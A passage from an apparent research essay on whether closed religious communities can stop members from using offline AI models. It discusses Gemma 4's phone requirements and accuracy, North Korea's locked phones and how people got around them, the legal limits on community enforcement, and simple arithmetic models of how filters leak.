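The phone model needs coarser rounding. E2B counts as 2.3 billion parameters, which take up 4.6 GB at 16 bits, too much for a phone with 6 GB of RAM that must also run everything else. The phone version mixes 2-bit and 4-bit rounding, averaging a little under three bits per parameter, which reduces the main weights to 0.8 GB. Working space, software and the parts that handle pictures and sound take additional memory. The Decoder reports a total of about 1.3 GB for E2B, on phones with 6 GB of RAM, and about 2.5 GB for the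 next model up, E4B, on phones with at least 8 GB.

Memory use varies widely by device. Google's *Gemma 4* reports tests in which E2B, running on the main processor, peaked at 0.6 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro, 1.7 GB on a Samsung S26 Ultra and 3.5 GB on a Windows laptop. Google's official files also work better than some unofficial conversions. In *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, the developer ndurner found several of these conversions inadequate on an iPhone with 6 GB and an iPad with 8 GB, because they were too big or answered questions about images poorly.

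### Why the file is larger than the memory it uses

The download for E2B is about twice the size of the memory the model occupies. The "E" stands for "effective", because the model has about 5 billion parameters but almost half of them are in large lookup tables. These tables supply a small set of numbers for each token at each layer. The phone needs only the few rows for the tokens it is processing, so it can leave the tables in storage and read from them as required.

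*litert-community/gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, a technical page on Hugging Face, the site where developers share most open-weight models, breaks down a 2.58 GB file. The main weights take 0.79 GB and always stay in memory, while the lookup tables take 1.12 GB and stay in storage. The remaining 0.67 GB or so is presumably mostly the vision and audio components, which load only when someone shows the model a picture or speaks to it.

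Speed is not a great obstacle either. Google measured E2B at 47 tokens a second on the Samsung's main processor and 30 on the laptop's. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist circuit board, it ran at 8 tokens a second. That is about six words a second, faster than most people read. E4B on the same board produced only 3 tokens a second, after a 20-second wait. Both phones in these tests were high-end models, so a cheap one would probably be slower.

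### How far behind the best models

A gaming computer can run much stronger models than a phone can. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best AI systems of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small open models are more likely to have been tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The card is most of the expense, because even if it draws 600 watts for half a minute to produce an answer, the electricity costs about a tenth of a cent.

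The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters and fits on such a card when compressed. It scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of March 2025, at 84% and 86% on the same tests. By this rough comparison, the lag in April 2026 was about a year, at the upper end of the earlier range. Google ran the Gemma tests itself, and its settings may have differed from those behind Epoch's figures.

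| Gemma 4 model | Compressed weights | Likely device | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.8 GB | Phone with 6 GB of RAM | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| E4B | 2.3 GB | Phone with 8 GB of RAM | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| 12B | 7.65 GB | Recent laptop | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| 26B-A4B | 16.2 GB | Desktop with a large gaming card | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| 31B | 19.2 GB | Desktop with a large gaming card | 85.2% | 84.3% |

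The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the sizes and scores in the table. By the same measure, the phone models are further behind. E2B scored 43.4% on the science questions, close to the 42% that Epoch lists for a version of GPT-4 released nearly two and a half years earlier, in November 2023. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, gave E4B 19 points on its general index that April, compared with 39 for the 31-billion-parameter model. E4B's predecessor had scored 6.

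People often quote much shorter lags for open-weight models in general. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a developer's calculation from Artificial Analysis scores, put the best open model of June 2026 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The gap is wider on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October.

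These figures don't apply to models that someone could run in a bedroom, because the open models that come within a few months of the frontier are too large. GLM-5.1, one of the leaders, has 744 billion parameters, so at 4 bits it would need 372 GB of memory, as much as twelve top gaming cards have. A member of a filtered household who wants privacy has to choose among models that are one to two and a half years behind the frontier.

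For many questions that hardly matters. The systems of late 2023 could already explain natural selection. In blind comparisons where people chose the better of two answers, the rating gap between Gemma's 31-billion-parameter model and the top closed model implies that people would prefer the closed one only about 58% of the time. The raters judged which answer they liked, not whether it was true, and the report gives no such ratings for the phone models. Still, the small gap suggests that a conversation like Malki's, about anger and large families, doesn't need the newest system.

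### What a phone-sized model gets right and wrong

The technical report describes E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B, a desktop model from March 2025 with over ten times as many parameters. E2B is well ahead in competition mathematics (37.5% to 20.8%) and in programming, but behind on MMLU-Pro (60.0% to 67.6%), which depends more on factual knowledge. Developers have evidently found it easier to fit reasoning ability into a small model than factual knowledge. In these tests, E2B and the other Gemma 4 models wrote out their reasoning first, while the older model had to answer immediately.

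A sheltered reader mostly needs facts. E2B got 40% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong and E4B got 31% wrong, even though the exam lists the right answer among up to ten options. Someone asking about the age of a manuscript can't give the model such a list. The exam questions are hard, so the error rate on ordinary questions should be lower, but a person who can't check the answers can't tell whether her question is hard or ordinary.

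The models are also less accurate when they work offline. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the 26-billion-parameter model answered 8.7% correctly without search and 17.2% with it, while the 31-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% and 26.5%. These questions are extremely difficult, and the report gives no figures on them for the phone models, which store even less knowledge.

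How a model handles questions it can't answer correctly matters as much as how many it can. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 questions in six fields. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. If two models each answer 15% of the questions correctly, one that gets all the rest wrong scores −70, while one that declines to answer the rest scores 15. A user with a search engine could tolerate the first model, but for one with no other source it might be worse than no model at all.

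Google trained Gemma 4 on examples that encourage hedging and admitting ignorance, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says this improved its scores for factual accuracy. The training can't have eliminated false answers, and the people most likely to depend on a hidden model may be the least prepared for them. David and Shomron's interviewees had grown up trusting whatever was in writing, and a phone model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

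The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Language models are most reliable on material that appeared thousands of times in their training text, in many wordings, such as the age of the Earth, the main arguments about who wrote the Torah, how contraception works and what depression feels like. They are least reliable on details that appeared once or twice, such as the name of a minor scholar, the wording of a regulation or the phone number of a hostel. A local model is therefore more reliable on the questions that trouble a doubter than on the practical details someone needs in order to leave.

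A reader can get around part of this by supplying the text herself. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could answer well about facts it had never learned if the conversation contained a summary of them. The phone version of E2B accepts up to 32,000 tokens, enough for a long chapter, and it can read a photographed page. So a girl who has one forbidden book and can't follow it can ask the model to explain it as many times as she needs, though its explanations may be wrong. E2B is somewhat less dependable at this than the larger E4B, scoring 83% compared with 95% on a test of finding things in texts of 32,000 tokens.

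### Yiddish and other small languages

The Decoder reports that the Gemma 4 models handle more than 140 languages, though that number is little indication of how well they handle each one. On a multilingual exam of general knowledge, E2B scored 67.4% and the largest model 88.4%. The technical report also gives speech recognition results for the phone models in twelve languages, which do not include Hebrew or Yiddish.

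A harder test in the same report gives some idea of how well small models handle rare languages. Testers gave each model half of a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in New Guinea, and asked for translations. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely each result overlaps with a reference translation. Translating into Kalamang, the largest model scored 52.9, E4B 37.8 and E2B 15.4. The gap was narrower in the other direction, 48.6 to 28.2.

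Yiddish has far more written material than Kalamang, including a large literature and text on the internet, and its closeness to German should help. The test also measures how well a model learns from a book it is given, not what it learned in training. But it shows how steeply the ability to work in an unfamiliar language can fall as models get smaller, and a phone model's Yiddish is probably clumsier and less accurate than its English. Its Pennsylvania Dutch, the language most Amish speak at home, should be worse still, because people seldom write it.

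This is less of a limit for Amish children, who learn to read in English, and for most Israeli Haredim, who speak Hebrew. It would most affect Hasidic boys in places like New York whose schools teach them little English. They would be asking questions in the language the model handles worst, and they'd have trouble checking its answers in any other.

### Old knowledge and the developer's rules

Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, so by October 2026 its knowledge was 21 months out of date, and the gap grows for as long as someone keeps the same file. This makes no difference to questions about Darwin, but it could mislead a yeshiva student who asks whether the army can call him up. The law and politics of Haredi conscription keep changing, and the model may describe the old position as if it were current.

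A downloaded model also comes with its developer's rules. Google trained Gemma 4 to avoid sexually explicit material, hate speech, harassment, child abuse material and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. Nothing in these rules would stop the model from discussing evolution, biblical criticism or how to tell one's parents about a loss of faith. The model might refuse to answer a young married woman's basic questions about sex if it mistook them for a request for explicit content, though Google says unjustified refusals are rare.

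A slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal to answer. The report acknowledges that models trained on large collections of text can absorb the social biases in that text. A local model may well favour thinking for oneself, as the chatbot in Bnei Brak did, but developers elsewhere make other choices. A model built to satisfy Chinese censors would be a poor guide to the Tiananmen killings but might still be a good guide to Genesis.

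Anyone who has the file can also retrain it, and Google counts more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models. Other people can therefore publish copies with the developer's refusals removed. A user also can't be sure what she has been given, because a retrained copy would look the same as the original. A community could circulate a copy trained to argue gently for staying, or a campaigner could circulate one trained to argue for leaving.

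### What it cannot supply

Fader's double-lifers mostly made their discoveries in library books and went online for company. A local model can supply much of the information they found in the library. It can also imitate some of the company, and if Malki's experience is typical, a lonely person may find real comfort in that. But it can't show a doubter that there are others like him in the next street, which is what the speaker at the 2014 rally feared. It can tell him that many people have had the same thoughts, but he has to trust that this is true, and he can't meet those people through the model.

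An offline model can't supply news or pass on a message. It can offer only what it retained from before 2025, and small models tend to get details such as telephone numbers wrong. The filtered chatbot in Bnei Brak gave its user contact details for support groups. Someone who asked an offline model for help in a crisis might get kind and sensible advice followed by a number that nobody answers, whereas an online service could have looked the number up.

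A model also cannot lend someone rent money, offer them a sofa for the month after they leave, or go with them to a custody hearing. It may help with money indirectly. People who leave often need the mathematics and English their schools left out, and E2B is better at working through a problem than at recalling facts. It can set exercises, explain mistakes and help draft a job application, so they don't have to pay a tutor or use one who might know the family. This study takes months or years to lead to wages, and they need somewhere to live in the meantime.

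### What a member would still have to obtain

A basic kosher phone can't run these models. Android Authority recommends E2B for mid-range phones and E4B for flagships, but both need fairly recent software, and many cheap or second-hand phones have less than 6 GB of RAM. Some families may find it easier to use a computer. At least 11% of Haredi families own one but have no internet connection at home, and a reasonably modern computer could run the smallest model unless someone had locked it against unapproved software.

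Getting the file used to take some skill. Until April 2026, phone users had to install Google's app from outside the official stores and set up a developer account. The app is now available free in both Apple's and Google's stores. For some people, the file may soon come with the phone. The Decoder reports that the two small Gemma models are the basis for the next version of Gemini Nano, the model Google builds into Android, and that the current version already runs on more than 140 million devices. Its built-in uses, such as suggesting replies and summarising recordings, are much more limited than open conversation, but other apps can use the model too. A community that approves ordinary Android phones with a filter on top may therefore also be approving a local model.

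Privacy depends on both the software and the living space. The model sends nothing out and the app keeps no record, so logs on the network or at the phone company would show nothing. But a parent who picks up the phone can still see the app or notice that more than two gigabytes of storage are gone, and in a crowded flat somebody may read the screen. A change in habits can also give someone away, as it did with Yisroel, even if the device never does.

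A member also has to know that such models exist. In the week of its release, Google's app was the fourth most downloaded free productivity app in Apple's store, behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, so anyone who browses the store could have come across it. A girl with a kosher phone has no app store, so she would have to hear about it from a friend or from a rabbi's warning, like the one that made Chaya curious about the internet.

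## Whether locked hardware can close the gaps

If that girl does hear about local models, she still needs a device that will run one. Her community could give its members phones that run only software it has approved. North Korea has sold phones like this for more than a decade, and the little evidence available suggests that most users never get past the controls. But its government also has to search for phones it didn't lock, using radio detectors, informers and the threat of forced labour, and it was still finding them in 2026. A religious community could issue similar phones, but the law would forbid many of the methods North Korea uses to find unlocked ones.

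### How a lock works

Locked hardware relies on digital signatures. Whoever approves software uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to calculate a signature for each file. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the check fails. A teenager who takes the phone apart and reads the public key therefore still can't approve software.

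The lock begins with verified start-up. When the phone is switched on, it first runs instructions from memory in the chip that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. These check the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after that, until the whole operating system is running. This stops someone from replacing a filtered system with an ordinary one. The phone's maker normally holds the signing keys. Some makers let owners turn the check off, so a community would need a model without that option.

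The operating system then has to check apps. An ordinary Android phone requires every app to be signed but accepts any developer's signature, so the signature shows only that an update comes from the same developer as the original. With few exceptions, iPhones run only apps that Apple has approved. A community phone would accept only apps signed by the community's filtering company, which would keep out hidden browsers and apps for running local models.

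An approved app can still open unapproved material. A video player can show any film, and an app that runs AI models can load any model file the user gives it. To prevent this, the phone would have to check signatures on files as well as apps. Mainstream phones don't do this because it would be very inconvenient. A bookkeeper, for example, couldn't open a client's spreadsheet until someone with a signing key had approved it.

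The last part is remote proof, which engineers call attestation. The chip contains a private key from the factory and uses it to sign a statement of which software the phone loaded at startup. A bank, a school or a network can check this statement before providing a service. Remote proof doesn't prevent tampering, but an altered phone loses the service. The chip's maker vouches for the key, so the school has to trust the maker as well as the pupil.

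A flaw in properly signed software can defeat all of these checks, and device jailbreaks usually exploit such a flaw. Whoever runs the lock therefore has to keep releasing fixes and make sure users install them. The system is otherwise sensible, but users can weaken it by delaying updates, as the yeshiva students did to keep a loophole open.

### North Korea's signature system

*Project Reveal* (Williams and Schiess, 2022) is the fullest published account of a lock on ordinary people's phones. Martyn Williams is a journalist who follows North Korean technology, and Niklaus Schiess is a security analyst. They examined a North Korean tablet, a phone released in 2019, and some official software, and interviewed two technically skilled people who had escaped North Korea. They couldn't read the phone's memory, so their account of its inner workings relies partly on older devices.

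The first North Korean smartphones did not check files for digital signatures. The authorities introduced the check around 2012, probably after noticing that people were watching foreign films on their phones, and spent about two years pushing owners to upgrade. The phones run a modified version of Android that recognises two kinds of signature. The government signs official apps and media, while the phone signs the photographs and recordings its owner makes. When a file arrives from elsewhere, the phone checks its type and signature and deletes it if either check fails. This applies to films, music, pictures, documents and apps, so it would also stop an app for running a local model.

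Williams and Schiess judged the system secure, noting that it uses standard 2048-bit cryptography. Later versions moved the check from individual apps to a deeper part of the operating system, which closed some early workarounds. But the state also needs a way to make exceptions, so it has official programs that can approve a file for one particular phone. The researchers obtained copies of these programs. The programs had expiry dates, but the approvals they produced remained valid afterwards on devices made from 2014 to 2019. The state had apparently never changed the keys.

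Every phone also has an app called Trace Viewer that takes screenshots while the phone is in use. Owners can see when it took each screenshot but can't delete them, and on newer phones they can't open them either. Nobody outside the government seems to know how much officials use the screenshots. Williams and Schiess found no evidence of large-scale remote surveillance through phones, so the app may work mainly by making people nervous.

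North Korea also restricts access to the network. In 2014, the authorities removed Wi-Fi from phones after North Koreans had used at least one foreign embassy's open Wi-Fi to reach the internet. Wi-Fi returned to central Pyongyang in 2018 as a closed service that requires an approved device, a particular SIM card and a password. The app that connects to it checks the device's properties. This resembles remote proof, but Williams and Schiess don't describe anything like a statement signed by the chip.

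### How many users got past it

Both escapees had known people who got round the phone controls. One, a former university student whom Williams and Schiess call Mr Park, said the necessary software circulated among computer science students and that it took him three attempts to make it work. The other, a former government programmer called Mr Kim, learned what he needed partly from the state, which sends programmers to China and encourages them to bring useful material home.

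Mr Kim guessed that fewer than 10% of people had tried to remove the controls. Mr Park thought about 30% of the university students he knew had done it. Both said the practice was far from common. Their estimates are impressions of the people around them, and skilled people presumably know more successful hackers than most North Koreans do.

Many of those who tried wanted something other than news. Some wanted a game, a photo filter or a different start-up screen. Others were preparing a phone for sale, because buyers judge how much a phone has been used by the number of stored screenshots. Skilled users also unlocked phones as a service, so one person could do it for many customers who didn't know how.

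The state responded by changing the phones. The method Mr Kim knew stopped working on models from about 2017 or 2018, and the 2019 phone lacked the connection the researchers had always used to examine earlier ones. A 2020 law then made it a crime to install a "phone manipulation program". Williams and Schiess give the penalty as at least three months of forced labour in one passage and up to three months in another. People whose phones lack the state's blocking software can also be fined. In July 2022, the authorities ordered every mobile phone user to update their software, according to Daily NK's *N. Korea tightens grip on the unauthorized use of mobile phones* (2022).

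### The phones of 2025 and 2026

The signature system and Trace Viewer remain in place, although phones are now much more common. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea's Cellular Sector* (2026) counts at least 24 domestic brands. Chinese factories appear to make all the handsets examined, and each North Korean brand then installs the controlled software. One brand, Madusan, sells at least six models, although the company also has interests in property, fishing and precious metals. A religious community would likewise need only a few competent engineers and a supplier willing to hand over control of the start-up keys, not its own factory.

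Estimates of how many people own these phones vary widely. Baek's *Digital Architecture of Control* (2024) puts the number of smartphone users at about 7 million, more than a quarter of the population. A former soldier, quoted by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in August 2026, guessed that about 10% of people had one. He said they cost around $250 on the black market, while an army officer earns less than $1 a month.

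Newer phones also interfere with what people write. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) describes one that takes a screenshot every five minutes and replaces popular South Korean words with approved ones. Lianhe Zaobao, citing a Wall Street Journal examination, reports that typing "South Korea" on a 2023 model produces a notice that the word is forbidden.

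The phone also identifies its owner. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with anonymous sources in the North, obtained two versions of a hidden app that links each user to a particular SIM card and device. Daily NK's *N. Korean smartphone app evolved from simple ID tool* reports that the older version ran only when another app needed it, while the newer one starts whenever the phone does and accepts only servers with state-issued certificates. In *North Korean smartphone stops working when taken to South, Chinese blogger says*, Hou (2026) reports the blogger's claim that his phone turned orange and kept restarting after he took it to South Korea. That could be a deliberate control, but this was a single phone and it may have broken.

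The closest parallel to a local model is the Ryongaksan Program, which appeared in 2026. Daily NK's *North Koreans turn to underground app for banned information* (2026) describes it as software with a large store of foreign material that people can search offline. The material includes entertainment, academic papers and technical advice on subjects such as construction and fertiliser. The program reportedly spread fast among students and technicians. In July, the authorities caught a 21-year-old student in Hamhung who had bought it in Pyongyang for $30, which is more than two years of an officer's official pay by the former soldier's figure.

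The report relies on one anonymous source and doesn't explain how the program got past the signature check. If it is accurate, a searchable library of forbidden material has been running on phones designed to reject every unapproved file. The authorities also relied mostly on people rather than technology to respond. Officials confiscated the student's phone, planned to seize the money in its payment app, and looked for the seller. The city's party committee warned that it would hold the heads of workplaces and neighbourhood units responsible for what their people copied.

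### What a kosher number proves

Kosher phones rely much less on cryptography. In Israel, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications developed the phones with the mobile companies and decides what counts as kosher. Makers generally remove forbidden functions from the firmware, the software built into the device, so there is no filtering app to delete. The committee's power comes from its certification, and the manufacturer or a technical contractor holds any signing keys.

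The distinctive number is a crude form of remote proof that someone uses a kosher phone, and a school secretary can check it without special equipment. But it is reliable only while the phone companies tie kosher numbers to kosher devices, because otherwise someone could use a kosher SIM card in a smartphone.

The reform proposed by Israel's communications minister would have broken that link. INSS says it would have required kosher SIM cards to work in other phones and ordinary SIM cards to work in kosher phones. The rabbinical committee would also have had to publish the list of numbers it blocks and explain each block, because critics accused the committee of acting arbitrarily. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* describes the change as letting people keep their number when they switched providers, which would also hide what kind of phone they had.

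Haredi leaders called the plan a more serious threat than the Holocaust. Their reaction makes more sense if the number was the main means of enforcement. The study of 1,905 forum posts found that people saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power, and as a boundary around the community. The minister could argue that a state should not run an identification system for rabbis to use against people who had never agreed to it. INSS replies that outside coercion tends to unite the community against it, and recommends making the committee more transparent without abolishing the code.

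The dispute also shows that the rabbis depended on the phone companies to issue the numbers and on the ministry to permit them, so one minister could threaten the system. North Korea's government does not have this problem because it controls both the network and the rules.

### The phone that isn't locked

A lock controls only the device it is on. A parent can give the school a kosher number and also keep a smartphone without tampering with anything. Even if a chip in the kosher phone signed an accurate statement about that phone every day, the school would not learn about the smartphone.

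North Korea has the same problem near its northern border, where people use smuggled phones on Chinese networks. RFA's *North Korea deploys handheld signal detectors to crack down on cross-border calls* (May 2025) reported that border officers had received new portable detectors. According to Daily NK, the Ministry of State Security ordered at the end of 2025 that border regions be cleared of Chinese phones in 2026, and complained that the phones' users "had yet to be uprooted".

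The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *"Komórki rakowe". Korea Północna nasila kontrole*, which relays a Daily NK report, describes the campaign that followed. Officers with detectors patrolled four or five times a day, and the number of teams in the area rose from two to four. The detectors narrowed down where a signal came from but often couldn't locate it exactly, so the ministry added people. Officers also called in suspects and promised not to punish anyone who confessed. Phone sellers paused business, as they had during earlier campaigns, and the report's source thought the pressure was making users harder to find.

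Some people are caught. Daily NK earlier reported that agents caught a money broker within a minute of his switching on a Chinese phone. But signal detectors can only find devices that transmit. A laptop running a local model offline gives off no phone signal, so the authorities would need to find the laptop or be told about it.

North Korea has also used informers and home searches to enforce its controls on information. For *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, Williams and Slavney (2024) interviewed 40 escapees and surveyed 100 residents. They cite estimates that as many as one person in 20 belongs to the surveillance system, and report that informers notice details such as a small change in when someone turns off the lights. Baek adds that failing to report another person's political offence is a crime. Escapees told her that in the late 2000s officers would cut the power to a block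 of flats to trap illegal discs in the players, and then go from door to door.

Even these measures have gaps. People who are caught can often bribe their way out of severe punishment, and Williams and Slavney suggest that the state likes digital surveillance partly because cameras can't be bribed. Controls on buying phones are also incomplete. Mr Park waited about three months for the police and security agency stamps he needed to buy one, but he says shops sold most of their stock to market brokers instead.

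A voluntary community in an open society could lawfully copy only some of this, though the details vary by country.

| Measure | In North Korea | In a community in an open society |
|---|---|---|
| Control of purchase | Official permission to own a phone; foreign phones illegal | Parents can refuse a child a device, but no one can forbid a shop to sell one to an adult |
| Searches | Street checks of phones and searches of homes | Parents can search a child's room; a search of an adult's home or phone needs consent |
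| Informers | A legal duty to report | Leaders can urge members to report each other but can't compel them; secretly tapping an adult's phone is usually a crime |
| Penalties | Fines, forced labour, and death for distributing foreign media | Exclusion from schools, honours and company, within the limits of discrimination and education law |

Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: North Korea* is the source for the death penalty. Exclusion from a community is much milder, but a family can still lose its friends and its children's school places. So the table understates how much pressure a close-knit community can apply without breaking any law. A community can also use agreements. A yeshiva can require students to hand in their phones for inspection, or a community could own the phones and lend them to members on condition that nobody alters them. But an adult who agrees to either can still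 buy a laptop.

The law treats children very differently from adults. Parents of an eleven-year-old can decide what she owns, search her belongings, ask her brothers what she has been doing, and punish her for hiding a phone. These are milder versions, within one household, of the four measures in the table. If the parents also give her a locked device, they could come close to a sealed environment while she lives at home. That would still depend on neighbours, libraries and friends following the same rules, and the parents' legal powers largely end when she becomes an adult.

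A lock is still useful to a community that can't hunt for second devices. It stops a member from misusing her approved phone, so to get around the filter she has to pay for another device, keep it charged and hide it. That may put off people who are merely curious, but probably not someone as determined to read what is forbidden as Yisroel was.

### Whether ordinary phones are becoming locked phones

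If Google and Apple locked everyone's phones more tightly, communities might not have to do it themselves. Google announced in August 2025 that standard Android phones would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, even if the apps came from outside its store. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule worldwide from 2027. After developers protested, it promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps if they accepted the risk.

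Google's developer check resembles North Korea's app check, since the phone would reject software from unknown sources. But Google checks who made an app, not whether its content suits a particular religion. The developer of an app for running local models can register like anyone else, and Google publishes such an app itself. A community could not veto an app because Google controls the check.

App-store age laws would give parents more direct help. Utah passed the first in March 2025, requiring app stores to establish users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Texas passed a similar law, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the right to free speech. California's milder law, which takes effect in 2027, requires the operating system to ask for the user's age during set-up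 and pass an age range to apps.

Where a consent rule applies, a sixteen-year-old couldn't quietly install an AI app on a phone registered in her own name. The rule wouldn't cover a phone registered to an adult, or a model somebody copied onto a family computer. It also stops applying at eighteen, about the age when many people in close-knit communities face decisions about marriage.

Some manufacturers now sell filtering as a feature. In August 2025 the Finnish company HMD launched a children's phone in Britain with built-in software that blocks nude images in every app and in the camera. Like North Korea's file signatures, the software controls what an approved app can display, but it analyzes the image itself, so nobody has to sign each file. This is far more convenient but less reliable, because the software makes mistakes. It also only detects nudity, so it wouldn't block an argument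 about who wrote the Torah.

Other evidence suggests that locked hardware may not close the gaps. EU law has made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. Ordinary laptops still run almost anything their owners install. Some phones come with local AI models built in by the manufacturer, and tighter locks wouldn't block these because they count as approved software.

Communities can already have their own allow list on a mainstream phone without waiting for these changes. Employers and schools use management software to limit the phones they own to approved apps, and a filtering company can do the same for a customer who asks. The list stays in place unless the owner cancels the service.

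The simplest defence against local models is a phone with little memory, which requires no keys. E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, is meant for phones with far more memory than a basic handset has, and a jailbreak can't add memory. Some other models are small enough for a weak phone, but they contain much less knowledge. The protection may weaken as developers fit more into smaller models and as cheap phones improve, and it doesn't suit people whose work requires a modern smartphone. It also doesn't block services that let people talk to an AI by phone call.

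## Whether a filter has to be perfect: models of leakage and monitoring

Every filter now in use, including locked phones, leaves gaps, but a community may be able to tolerate them. A single leak may defeat a filter meant to stop anyone from ever learning a particular fact, such as a leader's misconduct. But a filter meant to keep most young people in the faith can leak for decades and still succeed, and the high retention rates of the Haredim and the Amish suggest that some do. Its success depends on how many people get access, how widely they share what they learn, and how many of them the community can catch. Nobody has measured most of these quantities in a religious community, so arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate how they interact but can't estimate them.

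### One leak or two hundred

Suppose a community has 1,000 young people, and each has the same chance *p* of getting unfiltered access in any year, independently of the others. Over five years there are 5,000 opportunities for a leak, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000. The expected number who get access is 1,000 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^5).

| Yearly chance for each person | Chance of at least one leak in five years | Expected number with access after five years |
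|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 5 |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 49 |
| 5% | Almost 100% | 226 |

If each person's yearly chance of getting access is 0.1%, at least one leak is 99% likely, yet about 995 of the 1,000 young people never get access. At 5%, a leak is only slightly more likely, but about 23% of the young people get access. The middle column is enough to support the claim that sealed environments always leak, but the claim that filters fail also requires a large number in the last column and some evidence of what people do with their access.

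Real leaks are not independent, because friends share phones and a girl who finds an unlocked laptop may tell her sister. If access always came to groups of ten at once, the 0.1% case would still give five people access on average, but the chance of any leak in five years would fall from 99% to 39%. Most communities would have no leak, and the rest would have at least ten people with access.

People also differ in how much they want to get out. The 5% case assumes that everyone faces the same risk every year. If 50 determined people all got past the filter in the first year and the other 950 never tried, the first-year count would be the same, but the total after five years would still be 50 instead of 226.

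Many people with access may not use it for what the community fears most. Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access, and at most two in 100 became regular readers of foreign news. At that rate, the 226 people in the table would include about five regular readers of forbidden arguments. The true number would probably be higher, because people who break a rule to get access usually want something from it, though they may only want films.

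### Why inconvenience can be enough

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that censorship can be very effective even when people can easily get around it. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) divides China's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people. Friction, such as the Great Firewall, her main example, acts like a tax by making information take more time or money to get. Flooding buries unwelcome information under distractions. Roberts and her colleagues estimated that Chinese government workers post about 448 million distracting comments on social media each year.

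Friction stops most people from getting around a filter. Roberts cites surveys in which only 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. Mainland China had roughly 100 times as many people online as Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, but about the same number of regular Twitter users showed a location in each. Researchers asked people who knew it was possible to get past the firewall why they hadn't done it. Many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear. People who did get past it tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics, so Roberts calls friction a regressive tax.

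A kosher phone also adds friction, but Haredi communities rely much more on fear than the Chinese state does with ordinary citizens. Roberts found that China mostly reserved punishment for journalists, activists and others with large audiences, while a Haredi school can turn away any family's children. Religious communities could also use flooding. The thousands of engaging, approved novels in Shlegeris's scenario would leave a child with less time and less reason to look elsewhere.

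Friction works best when people don't notice it. In one survey Roberts describes, only half of urban Chinese internet users knew the firewall existed, and people who did notice censorship often became angry. Haredi leaders can't hide their filters, since they announce them at rallies and have parents sign contracts. Members who think of the filter as protection may not resent it, but each announcement reminds them that there is something to look for.

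Someone using a VPN to get around a filter has to keep paying for it and keep it working, while someone using a local model spends almost all the money and effort at the start. A person who gets the device and model file from a friend avoids even that, though she still has to fear discovery. This follows from Roberts's reasoning about censorship as a tax, but no one has measured it among users of local models.

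### When a few informed members matter

Counting only the people with access understates a leak if they tell others. A simple model from epidemiology uses *R*, the average number of new people each informed person tells. If *R* is below 1, the leak dies out after reaching a total of *n* ÷ (1 − *R*) people, where *n* is the number who started with the information. If *R* is above 1, the leak can keep spreading until there is no one new to tell.

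If each informed person had the 12.7-point effect that one informed Beijing student had on a roommate, *R* would be about 0.38 with three roommates, and five initial leaks would inform about eight people in total. With ten equally close friends, *R* would be 1.27 and the information could spread through the community. This illustration goes beyond the data, because Chen and Yang studied students who had read the news themselves, and a roommate who only heard about it may have less to tell. In a religious community, fear of being reported would lower *R*, while big families and shared study halls could raise it.

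A few people can also matter by making others willing to speak, even if they tell no one a new fact. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the general problem in 1978. In a school version of the problem, 100 students all have private doubts. One will admit to them whatever anyone else does, another will once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up speaking. But if the student waiting for one person is replaced by one waiting for two, only the first student ever speaks. The average willingness to speak is almost the same in both schools, so a head teacher could hardly tell them apart with a survey.

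The double-lifers Fader studied had like-minded company online for years and mostly kept up appearances, which suggests that many people need a great deal of encouragement before they speak openly. News of a scandal probably spreads further than scholarship, because a report that a respected leader has harmed children concerns every parent and takes one sentence to repeat, while the argument that several people wrote the Torah takes an evening to explain. Timing matters too, because a sudden block like the one Hobbs and Roberts studied drives many people to look at the same time.

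A local model could make complicated material easier to pass on, because copying a model file loses no detail, unlike retelling a rumour, and the person who hands it over doesn't have to explain anything. The closest thing to evidence is the single report of an offline library spreading among North Korean students.

### Looking for hidden devices

Shlegeris expects monitoring, more than blocking, to close the remaining gaps. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 people have a hidden device, and that an AI correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

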